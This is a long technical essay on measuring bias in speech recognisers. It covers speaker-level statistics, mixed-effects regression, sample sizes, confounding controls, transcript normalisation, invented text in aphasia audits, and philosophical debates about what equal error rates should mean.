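Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared the effect on recognition errors of leaving out "is" or "are" with that of shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 speakers. The missing verb raised the utterance's error rate more. The shortened ending mostly affected the transcription of that one word, and its effect on word error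 rate was statistically significant for only one recogniser. Someone reading a script aloud may still say "tes'", but the script already includes "is" and "are", so the test loses the feature that raised the error rate more.

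## How sampling, statistics and text cleaning change the measured gap

Two analysts can run the same recogniser on the same recordings and disagree about whether it passes a parity test if they count speakers differently, control for different attributes, or clean the transcripts differently before scoring.

LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, has two test sets, Test-Clean and Test-Other. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech and compared its word error rate (WER) for men and women. The men's WER was 0.86 times the women's on Test-Clean and 1.34 times the women's on Test-Other. Both differences were statistically significant by the usual test, so the recogniser seemed biased against women on Test-Clean and against men on Test-Other.

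*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) reports the same reversal with Qwen2-Audio, a newer and different kind of model. Its WER was 3.2% for men and 4.5% for women on Test-Clean, but 6.9% for men and 5.9% for women on Test-Other. Because the reversal appears in two such different models, it more likely comes from the speakers in the test sets and the books they read than from the models. Test-Clean has 40 speakers and Test-Other has 33.

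### Why recordings by one speaker are not independent

The usual test treats recordings as independent. The analyst calculates the ratio of the two groups' WERs and estimates its 95% confidence interval with the bootstrap, by randomly resampling the test recordings many times and recalculating the ratio each time. If the interval excludes 1, the gap counts as significant.

But recordings by one person resemble each other, because they share a voice and accent, and usually a microphone and room. Suppose a set has 20 men with 100 recordings each, and one of the men is very hard to transcribe. A new sample of 20 men probably wouldn't include anyone like him. Drawing recordings at random still puts about 100 of his into every draw, so the ratio hardly varies and the interval comes out too narrow. Lin and colleagues recommend drawing whole speakers instead, each with all their recordings. The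 hard-to-transcribe man is then missing from some draws and appears two or more times in others, which widens the interval.

### The mixed-effects Poisson regression

Liu, Veliche and Peng built the dependence into a statistical model. It is a fuller version of the regression that Veliche and colleagues later fitted to Fair-Speech. For recording *j* by speaker *i*,

$$C_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{f(i)} + r_i + \theta^{\top} x_{ij}, \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

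The symbols have the same meanings as they did there: C is the number of errors, λ is its expected value, N is the number of words, f(i) is the speaker's group, μ is the effect of that group, and r is the effect of the individual speaker. A Poisson distribution describes counts with no upper limit, which suits errors because they can outnumber the words. Raising *e* to the difference between two groups' μ gives the ratio of their error rates.

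The speaker effects r follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which the fitting procedure estimates from the data. They are called random effects because the speakers are treated as a sample from a larger population. In the extra term, x holds other known properties of the recording, such as the speaker's age or the noise level, and θ holds their weights. μ and θ are fixed effects, and a model with both fixed and random effects is a mixed-effects model.

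The researchers tested the method on simulated data with no true gap between the two groups. Each group had 5,000 recordings of ten words, and a typical speaker had a WER of 5%. A sound test at the 95% confidence level should falsely detect a gap in about 5% of such trials.

| Speakers per group | Variation between speakers (σ) | False alarms, ordinary test | False alarms, mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
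| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

A σ of 0.4 means that a speaker one standard deviation above the norm has about 1.5 times the typical error rate. With 100 speakers per group and this much variation, differences between speakers add about four times as much variance to a group's average as chance errors do. The ordinary test leaves out nearly all of the variance from speaker differences.

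A second simulation tested the effect of a confounder, a factor such as noise that raises the error rate and affects one group more often. The confounder raised errors by about 11%. When it was present in 60% of one group's recordings and 40% of the other's, the ordinary test gave false alarms in 12.1% of trials. At 90% and 10%, the false alarm rate was 83.3%. The model's rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.8%, but only because the researchers had specified which recordings had the confounder.

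On LibriSpeech, the model's estimates were close to the raw ratios, but the intervals were much wider. The men's error rate was 0.88 times the women's on Test-Clean (95% interval 0.67 to 1.14) and 1.28 times on Test-Other (0.93 to 1.76). Neither difference is significant, but this is weak evidence of parity because the second interval includes a 76% higher error rate for men. When the researchers added a numerical summary of each sentence's wording to the model, the ratios moved to 1.01 and 1.19, which suggests that some of the difference came from the text.

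These simulations are an easy test, because the simulated errors came from the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted. Real errors are less regular. A recogniser stuck in a loop can insert a hundred words at once, far more than a Poisson distribution would predict. Liu's 2026 version of the model separates insertions, which have no limit, from deletions and substitutions, which can't exceed the number of words spoken.

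The model also gives both groups the same σ. If the typical speaker has a WER of 10% in both groups, but σ is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, the average WERs are 10.2% and 13.8%, because the second group has more speakers with very high WERs. The ratio of the typical speakers' WERs would be 1, even though the second group's average is 35% higher.

### A leaderboard score built on the model

Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, turned a regression of this kind into a public ranking. They run each recogniser on 2,648 recordings from Fair-Speech, a tenth of the corpus, and use the regression to predict a WER for each group. Within an attribute such as gender or ethnicity, the group with the lowest predicted WER gets 100 points, the group with the highest gets 0, and the others fall in between. The attribute's score is the average of these points, weighted by group. If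 the gap is statistically significant, with a p-value under 0.05, they multiply the score by p/0.05. The average over attributes is the overall fairness score, and the final score is

$$\mathrm{FAAS} = 10 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{overall fairness score}}{\mathrm{WER}}\right)$$

| Model | WER | Fairness score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 6% | 56.57 | 29.41 |
| Whisper-tiny | 24% | 64.78 | 24.25 |
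| wav2vec2-large | 43% | 48.56 | 20.51 |
| HuBERT-large | 40% | 42.94 | 20.31 |
| wav2vec2-base | 48% | 45.86 | 19.82 |

The scaling discards the size of the gap. Women get 100 points and men get 0 whether their respective WERs are 5.0% and 5.1% or 5% and 50%. The final scores can differ only through the penalty, which depends on p, a measure of how unlikely the observed gap would be if the groups were equal. A p of 0.049 leaves 98% of the score and a p of 0.001 leaves 2%. When a gap is real, p shrinks as the test set grows, so the same recogniser would get a lower fairness score on the whole of Fair-Speech than on a tenth of it.

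Halving the word error rate (WER) adds about 3 points to the final score, as does doubling the fairness score. The five models' error rates differ by up to a factor of eight and their fairness scores by up to a factor of 1.5, so accuracy largely determines the ranking. The one exception is wav2vec2-large, which ranks above HuBERT-large despite a slightly higher error rate.

### How many speakers a comparison needs

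If speakers are the unit of evidence, an audit needs enough of them. Herron and colleagues give a rule for the number *n* in each group:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap the analyst wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, now in ordinary units. The two z values come from the normal distribution. One sets the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the other sets the chance of detecting a real one.

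Their example uses 95% confidence, an 80% chance of detection, a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and gives about 35 speakers per group. They describe the test as one-sided, meaning it can detect a gap in only one direction. But the z values for a one-sided test are 1.645 and 0.842, so the rule gives 2 × 2.487² × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 28 speakers. The stated 35 fits a two-sided test, where the first z value is 1.96. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which group will do worse should use the two-sided figure.

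The number grows with the square of σ/δ:

| Gap to detect | Standard deviation between speakers | Speakers per group (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 points | about 35 |
| 5 points | 15 points | about 141 |
| 3 points | 15 points | about 392 |
| 3 points | 5 points | about 44 |

If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, Scott and colleagues' audit, with four speakers per group, could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. With 17 speakers, the size of Fair-Speech's smallest ethnic group, the minimum is about 14 points. Longer recordings help only a little, because they make each speaker's error rate more precise but don't reduce the differences between speakers.

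Comparing many groups can also produce false findings. Seven ethnic groups form 21 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about one pair on average even if all seven groups had equal error rates. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold to limit the share of false findings among the reported gaps.

### Fair-Speech with other attributes held fixed

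Herron and colleagues applied their advice to Fair-Speech, using Whisper-medium and two models from the wav2vec family. They first compared the groups without adjustment, and some of the results looked wrong. Speakers aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group. Men's error rate was about double women's, a much larger gap than other studies find. Native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while speakers of several other first languages did significantly better.

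The age result is a check on the method. Voices change little in middle age, so a gap between two middle-aged groups probably reflects some other difference between them. Matching speakers on the other recorded attributes removed the significant age and gender gaps, but not the gap between Black and White speakers.

Black speakers had a higher error rate than average whichever other attributes the researchers held fixed. Error rates still differed by gender within some combinations of attributes, with women's much higher than men's in some and much lower in others. Splitting 593 speakers by five attributes also leaves few in each combination, so the test could have missed a modest gender gap.

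First language and ethnicity were hard to separate because all the native Mandarin speakers were Asian and almost all the native Spanish speakers were Hispanic. So the researchers compared ethnic groups among native English speakers only. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all three models, which supports Ginjala and colleagues' explanation of why native speakers seem to do badly on this corpus.

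Among narrow subgroups, Whisper performed worst on a set of Native Hawaiian speakers, even though it performed much better on Native Hawaiian speakers overall than on Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that picking the extremes from many small subgroups makes a false finding more likely.

### When a control hides the harm

Holding attributes fixed can also hide real harm. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. The legal scholar Ian Ayres later pointed out that a regression controlling for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap in hiring, even though the diploma rule was the practice being challenged.

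Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, follow Ayres in calling this included-variable bias. The better-known opposite is omitted-variable bias, in which the analyst leaves out a relevant variable, like the uneven rates of Parkinson's disease in Herron and colleagues' example. Jung and colleagues give vocal register as an example of a bad control in a test for gender discrimination. An analyst could easily make that mistake in speech recognition, because pitch affects error rates and might seem to be a technical property of the recording.

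Some of the controls in the studies above are open to this objection. Herron and colleagues removed recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise, although they note that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech are more likely to have such recordings. They also removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean. This keeps one odd recording setup from distorting a small group's error rate, but it also drops the speakers whom the recogniser transcribes worst.

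Liu's 2026 model controls for the meaning of each sentence as the tested model represents it. In a simulation where a gender gap came only from men getting easier questions, this control reduced the ratio of men's scores to women's from 1.12 to the true value of 1.00. But a recogniser may do badly on African American grammar because its training data contained little of it. The sentence representations probably reflect that grammar, so controlling for them would remove part of the bias that the audit was meant to find.

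Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for the quantity that would justify a difference in treatment. They used everything officers recorded in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared search rates among people with similar chances. The gaps between white people and Black and Hispanic people were substantially larger than in a regression with all the usual controls.

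A speech equivalent might control for how hard a recording is for human listeners. The weakness of this control is that listeners who don't know a dialect find it harder to understand. Amazon's transcribers disagreed more often when transcribing the users Alexa understood worst. A simpler remedy is to publish the gap with and without controls, and to name the controls.

### An audit of speakers with aphasia

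Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with aphasia may pause for a long time, repeat themselves or lose words, and many find typing hard too, so speech recognition could help them a great deal. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six services on recorded interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model they used, so the error rates are history. The way the gaps vary with the method is still instructive:

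| Service | WER, aphasia | WER, no aphasia | Gap, words pooled | Gap, words pooled, matched sample | Gap, average of recordings | Gap, average of recordings, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Google | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenAI Whisper | 14% | 6% | 8 points | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Amazon | 16% | 8% | 8 points | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 2 | 11 | 2 |
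| AssemblyAI | 17% | 8% | 9 points | 5 | 11 | 4 |

Every service did worse for people with aphasia under every method, so that finding is solid, but the size of the gap is much less certain. If a parity test allowed a gap of 5 points, Google's service would pass on the matched sample but fail on the full one.

The matched sample pairs recordings that are alike in the speaker's age, gender, race and education, the background noise and the number of words. Matching on word count is questionable because aphasia is partly responsible for short turns. People with aphasia spoke 27 words per turn on average, compared with 100 for the others. Matching also removed severe cases more often than mild ones, keeping 34% of the recordings from people with anomic aphasia, the mildest type, and 10% of those from people with global aphasia, the most severe. The small gaps in the matched sample therefore mostly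 describe mild aphasia.

The estimated effect of race also changed with the statistical model. In a linear regression on all the recordings, being African American significantly increased the WER, by 4.9 points. In a mixed-effects model of the same recordings, the increase was about 1 point and not significant. The sample had only 38 African American speakers, and 34 of them had aphasia.

Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing when a speaker paused for long, and its WER was 79%. The researchers switched to a version that kept transcribing through pauses. That is a fair test of the technology, but customers who kept the default would have had worse service. The researchers also dropped every recording that contained a word they could not write in ordinary spelling. Made-up and distorted words are a symptom of some kinds of aphasia, so this probably made the measured gap smaller than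 the real one.

A single average for all people with aphasia hides large differences between them. Across the six services, the WER was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. By type of aphasia, it ranged from 11.7% for anomic to 30.5% for global. Whisper had the third-lowest WER of the six for people with anomic aphasia and the highest for those with global aphasia, although only 12 people had the latter.

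### Five ways to clean a transcript

Mei and colleagues scored the transcripts with five levels of text standardisation, all of them defensible. Suppose that a speaker says "w- we we went um to the to the shop" and the recogniser prints "we went to the shop". The WER depends on the cleaning:

| Removed from both transcripts | Reference after cleaning | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | w- we we went um to the to the shop | 5/10 = 50% |
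| Fillers | w- we we went to the to the shop | 4/9 = 44% |
| Fillers and word fragments | we we went to the to the shop | 3/8 = 38% |
| Also repeated words | we went to the to the shop | 2/7 = 29% |
| Also repeated phrases | we went to the shop | 0% |

A recogniser that printed every sound would score 0% in every row. The result therefore depends on how well the cleaning fits the habits of the service. Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments, for example, while most of the others removed them. These are the average WERs per recording in the audit, for people with and without aphasia:

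| Service | No cleaning | Fillers removed | Full cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 78% / 42% | 20% / 10% | 19% / 10% |
| Google | 32% / 18% | 23% / 11% | 21% / 11% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% / 32% | 26% / 12% | 23% / 10% |
| Amazon | 58% / 32% | 25% / 13% | 24% / 12% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 37% | 28% / 15% | 26% / 15% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% / 36% | 30% / 14% | 24% / 13% |

Removing fillers alone moved Rev AI from last place to first for people with aphasia. Full cleaning cut Rev AI's gap in error rates between the two groups from 36 points to 9, but the ratio between those rates stayed near 1.9. Whisper was slightly ahead of Amazon with no cleaning, slightly behind with only fillers removed, and ahead again after full cleaning. The paper's text puts Amazon ahead after full cleaning, but its figures put Whisper ahead.

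Many researchers clean text by default with the software that OpenAI released with Whisper. Mei and colleagues trace its rules to Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 audit of racial disparities. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that the software handles English in detail but other languages only in a basic way, and that neglecting how numbers are written can change WER by up to 2%. A comparison between English speakers and speakers of another language could include a gap of that size that is unrelated to how well the system recognizes speech.

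### Invented text

Some recognisers occasionally produce fluent text that has no basis in the recording. In an example that Mei and colleagues take from earlier research, a speaker mentioned falling ill with "viral something", and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". In a medical record, that addition could mislead a doctor, but WER counts it the same as any other inserted words.

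Mei and colleagues looked for such text by using automatic scores to pick out the 1,198 most suspicious of 6,185 recordings, then reading the transcripts and listening where necessary. They confirmed 56 cases, all from Whisper, and 53 of them came from people with aphasia. These cases made up about 1.2% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 0.2% of the others, a ratio of about 7. Whisper's WER ratio between the same groups was only about 2.3. The true numbers may be higher, since nobody checked the less suspicious transcripts.

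In 35 of the cases Whisper produced words in another language, and in 16 it produced phrases typical of video captions or websites. Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording had no speech. That share averaged 30% for people with aphasia and 18% for those without.

A separate count of insertions wouldn't have exposed Whisper's invented text. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper, Rev AI, Amazon and Microsoft all had an insertion rate of 5%, but only Whisper invented text. Auditors therefore need to report the rate of invented text separately. Finding it takes human listeners, because no automatic method is reliable enough yet, according to Mei and colleagues.

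### Who decides what the correct transcript is

Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia which of the five versions they wanted. All six who answered chose the most fully cleaned one because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Some wanted to be able to choose, and some thought a less cleaned version could help them track their progress in speech therapy. A doctor diagnosing aphasia may need every repetition kept. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers show that speakers' preferences, as well as auditors' habits, could guide how the text is cleaned.

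The choice affects ordinary speech too. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, compared a verbatim and a cleaned reference for the same recordings. The two references differed by 3.7% on a set of TED talks and by 12.1% on AMI, a set of meetings, although they had the same content. To separate content from style, the researchers measured the share of intended words missing from the machine's transcript and counted the rest of the WER as style. By that measure, style accounted for about 60% of Whisper's WER on the meetings. This is probably too high, because the method also counts invented words as style.

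Dialects are harder to deal with because transcribers disagree about grammar and spelling as well as hesitations. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of ten hours of African American English interviews. Linguists made one transcript and commercial transcribers made the other three. The transcripts differed from one another by 10% to 20%, measured as WER. The error rates of two recognisers rose or fell by about 5% depending on which transcript was the reference.

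Hesitations accounted for most of the differences that the researchers could classify, and African American grammar came second. One of the companies, Rev, where most of the paper's authors worked, told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber can't do both with a sentence such as "she happy". Heuser and colleagues suggest letting customers choose whether the transcript keeps the dialect's grammar.

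This kind of disagreement can create a gap between groups even if the recogniser mishears nothing. Suppose competent transcribers differ by 10% on one group's speech and by 5% on another's. A recogniser that perfectly followed one transcriber's style would still have a 5-point gap when scored against another transcriber's work. The effect is very large in Swiss German, because people speak dialect but the recogniser writes Standard German, and there are often several correct ways to write the same speech. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a WER of 25.6% and estimates that more than half of such penalties come from these differences in wording.

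One remedy is to score against several references. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, did this with transcripts written in opposing styles, and concluded that published error rates probably overstate the mistakes in content by a wide margin. However, the method can miss errors on dialect speech. If a speaker says "she happy" and one of the accepted references has "she is happy", a recogniser that always rewrites the dialect gets a perfect score on that sentence.

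## When equal error rates would mean equal usefulness

Even if an auditor has dealt with all these measurement problems and two groups of speakers truly have the same word error rate (WER), the system may be much more useful to one group than to the other, because people differ in what they need from a transcript, how easily they can correct it and what they would do without it.

### What a dictated word costs

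Nora and Joe both dictate their messages. Each takes 0.5 seconds to say a word and 5 seconds to correct an error. Both have a WER of 15%, a little above the highest rate that Mansoor and colleagues measured for dictation in a quiet room on default settings. Each therefore spends, per word,

$$0.5 + 0.15 \times 5 = 1.25 \text{ seconds}$$

Without dictation, Nora would type a word in 1.5 seconds. Joe, who has severe arthritis in his hands, would need 6 seconds. Dictation saves Nora 0.25 seconds a word and Joe 4.75 seconds, so on a 200-word message it saves Nora 50 seconds and Joe nearly 16 minutes.

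In general, let *a* be the time per word that a person's best alternative takes, *d* the time to dictate a word, p_k the share of errors that are of kind *k*, and c_k the cost of one such error. The gain per word is

$$\text{gain} = a - d - \mathrm{WER} \times \sum_k p_k\, c_k$$

An error takes time to correct, or can do harm if nobody corrects it. An audit of error rates measures only one of the quantities that determine how useful a system is. Equal word error rates (WER) guarantee equal usefulness if the groups also have the same mix of errors, lose equally important words, can correct errors equally fast, have equally good alternatives to speech recognition and don't have to change how they speak for the machine. Differences between the groups can cancel out by chance, but WER alone can't show whether they do.

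### How the assumptions fail

Some kinds of error take longer to correct than others. To correct an inserted word, Nora only has to delete it. A missing word is harder to notice, and she has to remember what she said. Suppose an insertion takes 3 seconds to correct and a deletion takes 8. At a WER of 15%, dictation takes her 0.95 seconds a word if all her errors are insertions, and 1.7 seconds, which is slower than typing, if they are all deletions. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine. A test can be equally accurate for two groups, but its errors may be mostly missed cases in one and mostly false alarms in the other, so some people in the first group go untreated and some in the second get treatment they don't need.

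Some errors also matter more than others. Markl and Lai point out in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* (2021) that a reader can often recover from "ask" in place of "asked", but that "can" in place of "can't" could seriously disrupt communication. If a recogniser mostly missed small words for one accent, and names and negatives for another, it would be much less useful to the second group even if the WERs were equal. According to Lin and colleagues, errors in medical dictation include wrong drug names and dosages.

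Which words matter also depends on the reader. Markl and Lai worked with audio diaries that people in Edinburgh and the surrounding Lothians recorded about the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers wanted to study how people spoke as well as what they said, so they needed the hesitations and false starts that Google's recogniser often left out. The people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked wanted transcripts without them.

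Correcting a transcript takes some people more effort than others. A blind user may have to listen to the whole transcript to find the errors, and a user with dyslexia may not notice them. Sometimes someone other than the speaker makes the corrections, as in the diary project, where the researchers did. Error rates for the 13 diarists ranged from 20.9% to 88.9%. The diarists with the lowest and highest rates were both Scottish speakers, so an average for Scottish English would have been a poor guide to the work that any one diary needed. Markl and Lai conclude that the extra labour for less fluent speakers and some second-language speakers could cancel out the benefit of using a recogniser. Recognisers have improved since then, but a transcript with nearly nine errors for every ten words is probably still slower to correct than to type from scratch.

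People also differ in what else they can rely on when a transcript is wrong. A hearing viewer who sees a garbled subtitle can listen to the programme, but a deaf viewer may have no other way to know what was said. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) calls differences of this kind unequal utility, and gives the example of a job interview, which is worth more to an unemployed applicant than to one who already has a job.

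The economist Amartya Sen made a more general version of this point against the philosopher John Rawls in *Equality of What?* (1979). Rawls had proposed judging how well off people are by their share of primary goods, things that everyone needs whatever their plans, such as rights and income. Sen replied that this would work quite well if people were very similar, but that their needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. WER has the same weakness as a measure of advantage, because it doesn't depend on who needs the transcript.

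The last assumption is that people can talk to the machine in their usual way. If Nora had to slow down to 0.8 seconds a word to be understood, dictation would take her 1.55 seconds a word, slightly longer than typing, but her WER would still be 15%. Lin and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a system that treats a long pause as the end of an utterance cuts off people who need time to find their words. A test on recordings already divided into utterances doesn't measure this.

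### Equal effort or equal gain

Joe types at a quarter of Nora's speed, so he probably also corrects errors more slowly than she does, contrary to the assumption so far. If each correction takes him 15 seconds, then with a WER of 15% he spends 2.75 seconds a word, more than twice Nora's 1.25 seconds. To match her time, he would need a WER of 5%, because 0.5 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.25.

Joe still gains more from dictation than Nora does, at 3.25 seconds a word against 0.25. If the aim is for the system to benefit both equally, his WER would have to rise. The table shows what Joe's WER would be under four definitions of equality, if Nora's stays at 15%:

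| What is equal | Joe's WER | Joe's time per word | Joe's gain per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 15% | 2.75 s | 3.25 s |
| Time spent per word | 5% | 1.25 s | 4.75 s |
| Seconds gained per word | 35% | 5.75 s | 0.25 s |
| Gain as a share of typing time | 30% | 5.00 s | 1.00 s |

Few people would defend giving Joe a WER of 35%, which would mean giving him a worse recogniser because he has the disadvantage of typing slowly. Equal gain is a bad definition of fairness here, but gain still matters, because people have no reason to use dictation unless it saves them time. The WER at which dictation stops saving time is (*a* − *d*)/*c*, which is 20% for Nora and about 37% for Joe. If both had a WER of 25%, an audit would find parity, but Nora would go back to typing while Joe would save 1.75 seconds a word by dictating.

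The definition of utility also affects whether a system counts as having become fairer. If a new recogniser cuts Joe's and Nora's WERs from 15% to 5%, the difference in their effort falls from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds a word, while the difference in their gain rises from 3 to 4 seconds. Whether equal WER means equal utility therefore depends on which utility should be equal.

### From a transcript to a benefit

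Hertweck and colleagues distinguish four spaces: what a person could become, what the person is actually like, what the data record and what the model predicts. Inequality between groups can enter at each step from one space to the next. Weerts and colleagues add a fifth, the utility space, for the net benefit or harm that a prediction brings to the person.

Raes and colleagues applied this framework to Dutch subtitles:

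| Space | In hiring | In subtitling |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | the ability to learn the job | the innate qualities of a voice |
| Construct | knowledge of the job | how the person actually speaks |
| Observed | years of experience on the CV | the recording |
| Decision | the predicted appraisal score | the machine's transcript |
| Utility | what an interview is worth to the applicant | the good or harm that the subtitles do |

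Their WER parity test, which allows a ratio of up to 1.25 between men and women, applies to the step from recording to transcript. Weerts and colleagues call an inequality that arises at this step technical bias. They argue that people who are alike in the relevant respects have a claim to be treated alike, which can justify requiring equal error rates when the model causes the difference. They rule out accuracy measures when the labels treated as correct are themselves biased against a group. In speech, that would include reference transcripts by people who misunderstand a dialect.

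In the subtitling study, the link between a transcript's accuracy and its benefit is still an assumption. Raes and colleagues list harms that subtitle errors can cause, such as giving the public a false impression of a speaker or making a programme harder to follow for deaf viewers and language learners. But they compare error rates for men and women who speak in the programmes, and many of these harms fall on viewers. Equal error rates for male and female speakers can't show whether deaf viewers get as much from a programme as hearing viewers do.

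Raes and colleagues also tried a measure closer to meaning. They used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, to compare each machine transcript with its reference. On read Dutch sentences, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of about 50% and a similarity score of 0.974 out of 1, while the medium model had a WER of about 8% and a score of 0.994. A measure that barely separates transcripts this different is no use for judging subtitles. They dropped it because it was unreliable and because BERT itself has gender biases. They kept WER because it is the most widely used measure in the field.

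### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Suppose for the sake of argument that WER does track usefulness, so that only the moral question is left. A company can choose between three recognisers for two groups of equal size:

| Recogniser | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 8% |
| Balanced | 5% | 7% |
| Lowest average | 2% | 7.5% |

A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, has to choose the equal recogniser, even though both groups would have fewer errors with the balanced one. Philosophers call this levelling down. The principle behind it, as Parfit (2012) states it in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, is that inequality is bad in itself when the people who are worse off neither chose nor caused it. If some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, the principle implies that it would be better in one way if everyone became completely blind.

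Moderate egalitarians reply that universal blindness would be better in one way but worse overall, since it would harm some people and help no one. They would choose the balanced recogniser over the equal one. Parfit thinks this reply is not enough, because a moral theory should also be right about what makes an outcome better, and many people can't believe that universal blindness would be better in any way. He calls the objection forceful but not decisive. Other egalitarians avoid the objection by treating equality as a duty of those in charge, whether or not it improves the outcome. On that view, a public broadcaster that everyone pays for may owe its speakers equally accurate subtitles.

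Developers can become strict egalitarians without meaning to, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call "strict egalitarianism by default". Most fairness measures report only the difference between groups, which can shrink because the worse-off group improved or because the better-off group got worse. When the researchers ran two fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the software closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results.

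The Dutch subtitles show how easily this could happen with WER. The medium Whisper model failed the parity test so narrowly that three more errors per 1,000 words in the women's subtitles would have brought it within the tolerance. The largest model passed, although it made more than twice as many errors as the medium model for both men and women. Removing layers from a recogniser had a similar effect in Kolluri and colleagues' tests, where the ratio between groups approached 1 as the output became useless.

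Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete on the strength of their transcripts. Weerts and colleagues compare choosing job applicants with detecting a disease. When interview places are limited, wrongly rejecting an applicant from one group frees a place for someone else, whereas a missed diagnosis in one group doesn't help patients in the other. If software ranks applicants by the transcripts of their video interviews, group B might get more jobs under the equal recogniser than under the balanced one, because group A would lose its advantage. With dictation and subtitles, one person's accurate transcript doesn't disadvantage anyone else.

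Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two American cases. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. In Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move. A hospital could likewise refuse to switch on a speech recogniser until it worked for all patients. Some patients would lose a useful service for a while, but the supplier would have a strong reason to improve it.

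Parfit instead defends the priority view, on which we have more reason to benefit people the worse off they are. He compares them to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, and would do so even if nobody were lower down. What matters is likewise how badly off a person is in absolute terms, so levelling down has no benefit and the balanced recogniser is better than the equal one.

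The choice between the balanced recogniser and the one with the lowest average error rate depends on how much priority the worse-off group gets. Compared with the balanced recogniser, the one with the lowest average makes 3 fewer errors per 100 words for group A and half an error more for group B. A prioritarian should prefer the balanced recogniser only if an error for group B counts more than six times as much as one for group A. Someone who considers only the worst-off group would always choose the balanced one.

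To apply the priority view, we also need to know who is worse off in general, which a higher WER doesn't show. A well-paid lawyer with a rare accent may get more errors than a poor man with a common one. If Joe could correct errors as fast as Nora, cutting the WER by one point would save either of them 0.05 seconds a word. Under the priority view, Joe should get the cut, because writing is harder for him. Someone who wanted to equalise gains would give it to Nora, because dictation helps her less.

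Egalitarians object that the priority view ignores inequality itself. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* compares a population in which some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one in which the levels are 20 and 10. Many people would think the richer population better overall, but it is hard to deny that its inequality is worse. If a company cut group A's WER from 5% to 1% and left group B's at 7%, a prioritarian would see only an improvement. But group B's error rate would go from 1.4 times group A's to seven times, and its speakers might reasonably conclude that the company was not building the product for them.

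A third position is that everyone should have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called it the doctrine of sufficiency. As *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) summarises it, what counts as enough may differ between people, depending on their aims and circumstances. If an 8% WER is good enough for everyone, all three recognisers are acceptable. But if "enough" means that dictation is faster than typing, the ceiling is 20% for Nora and about 37% for Joe.

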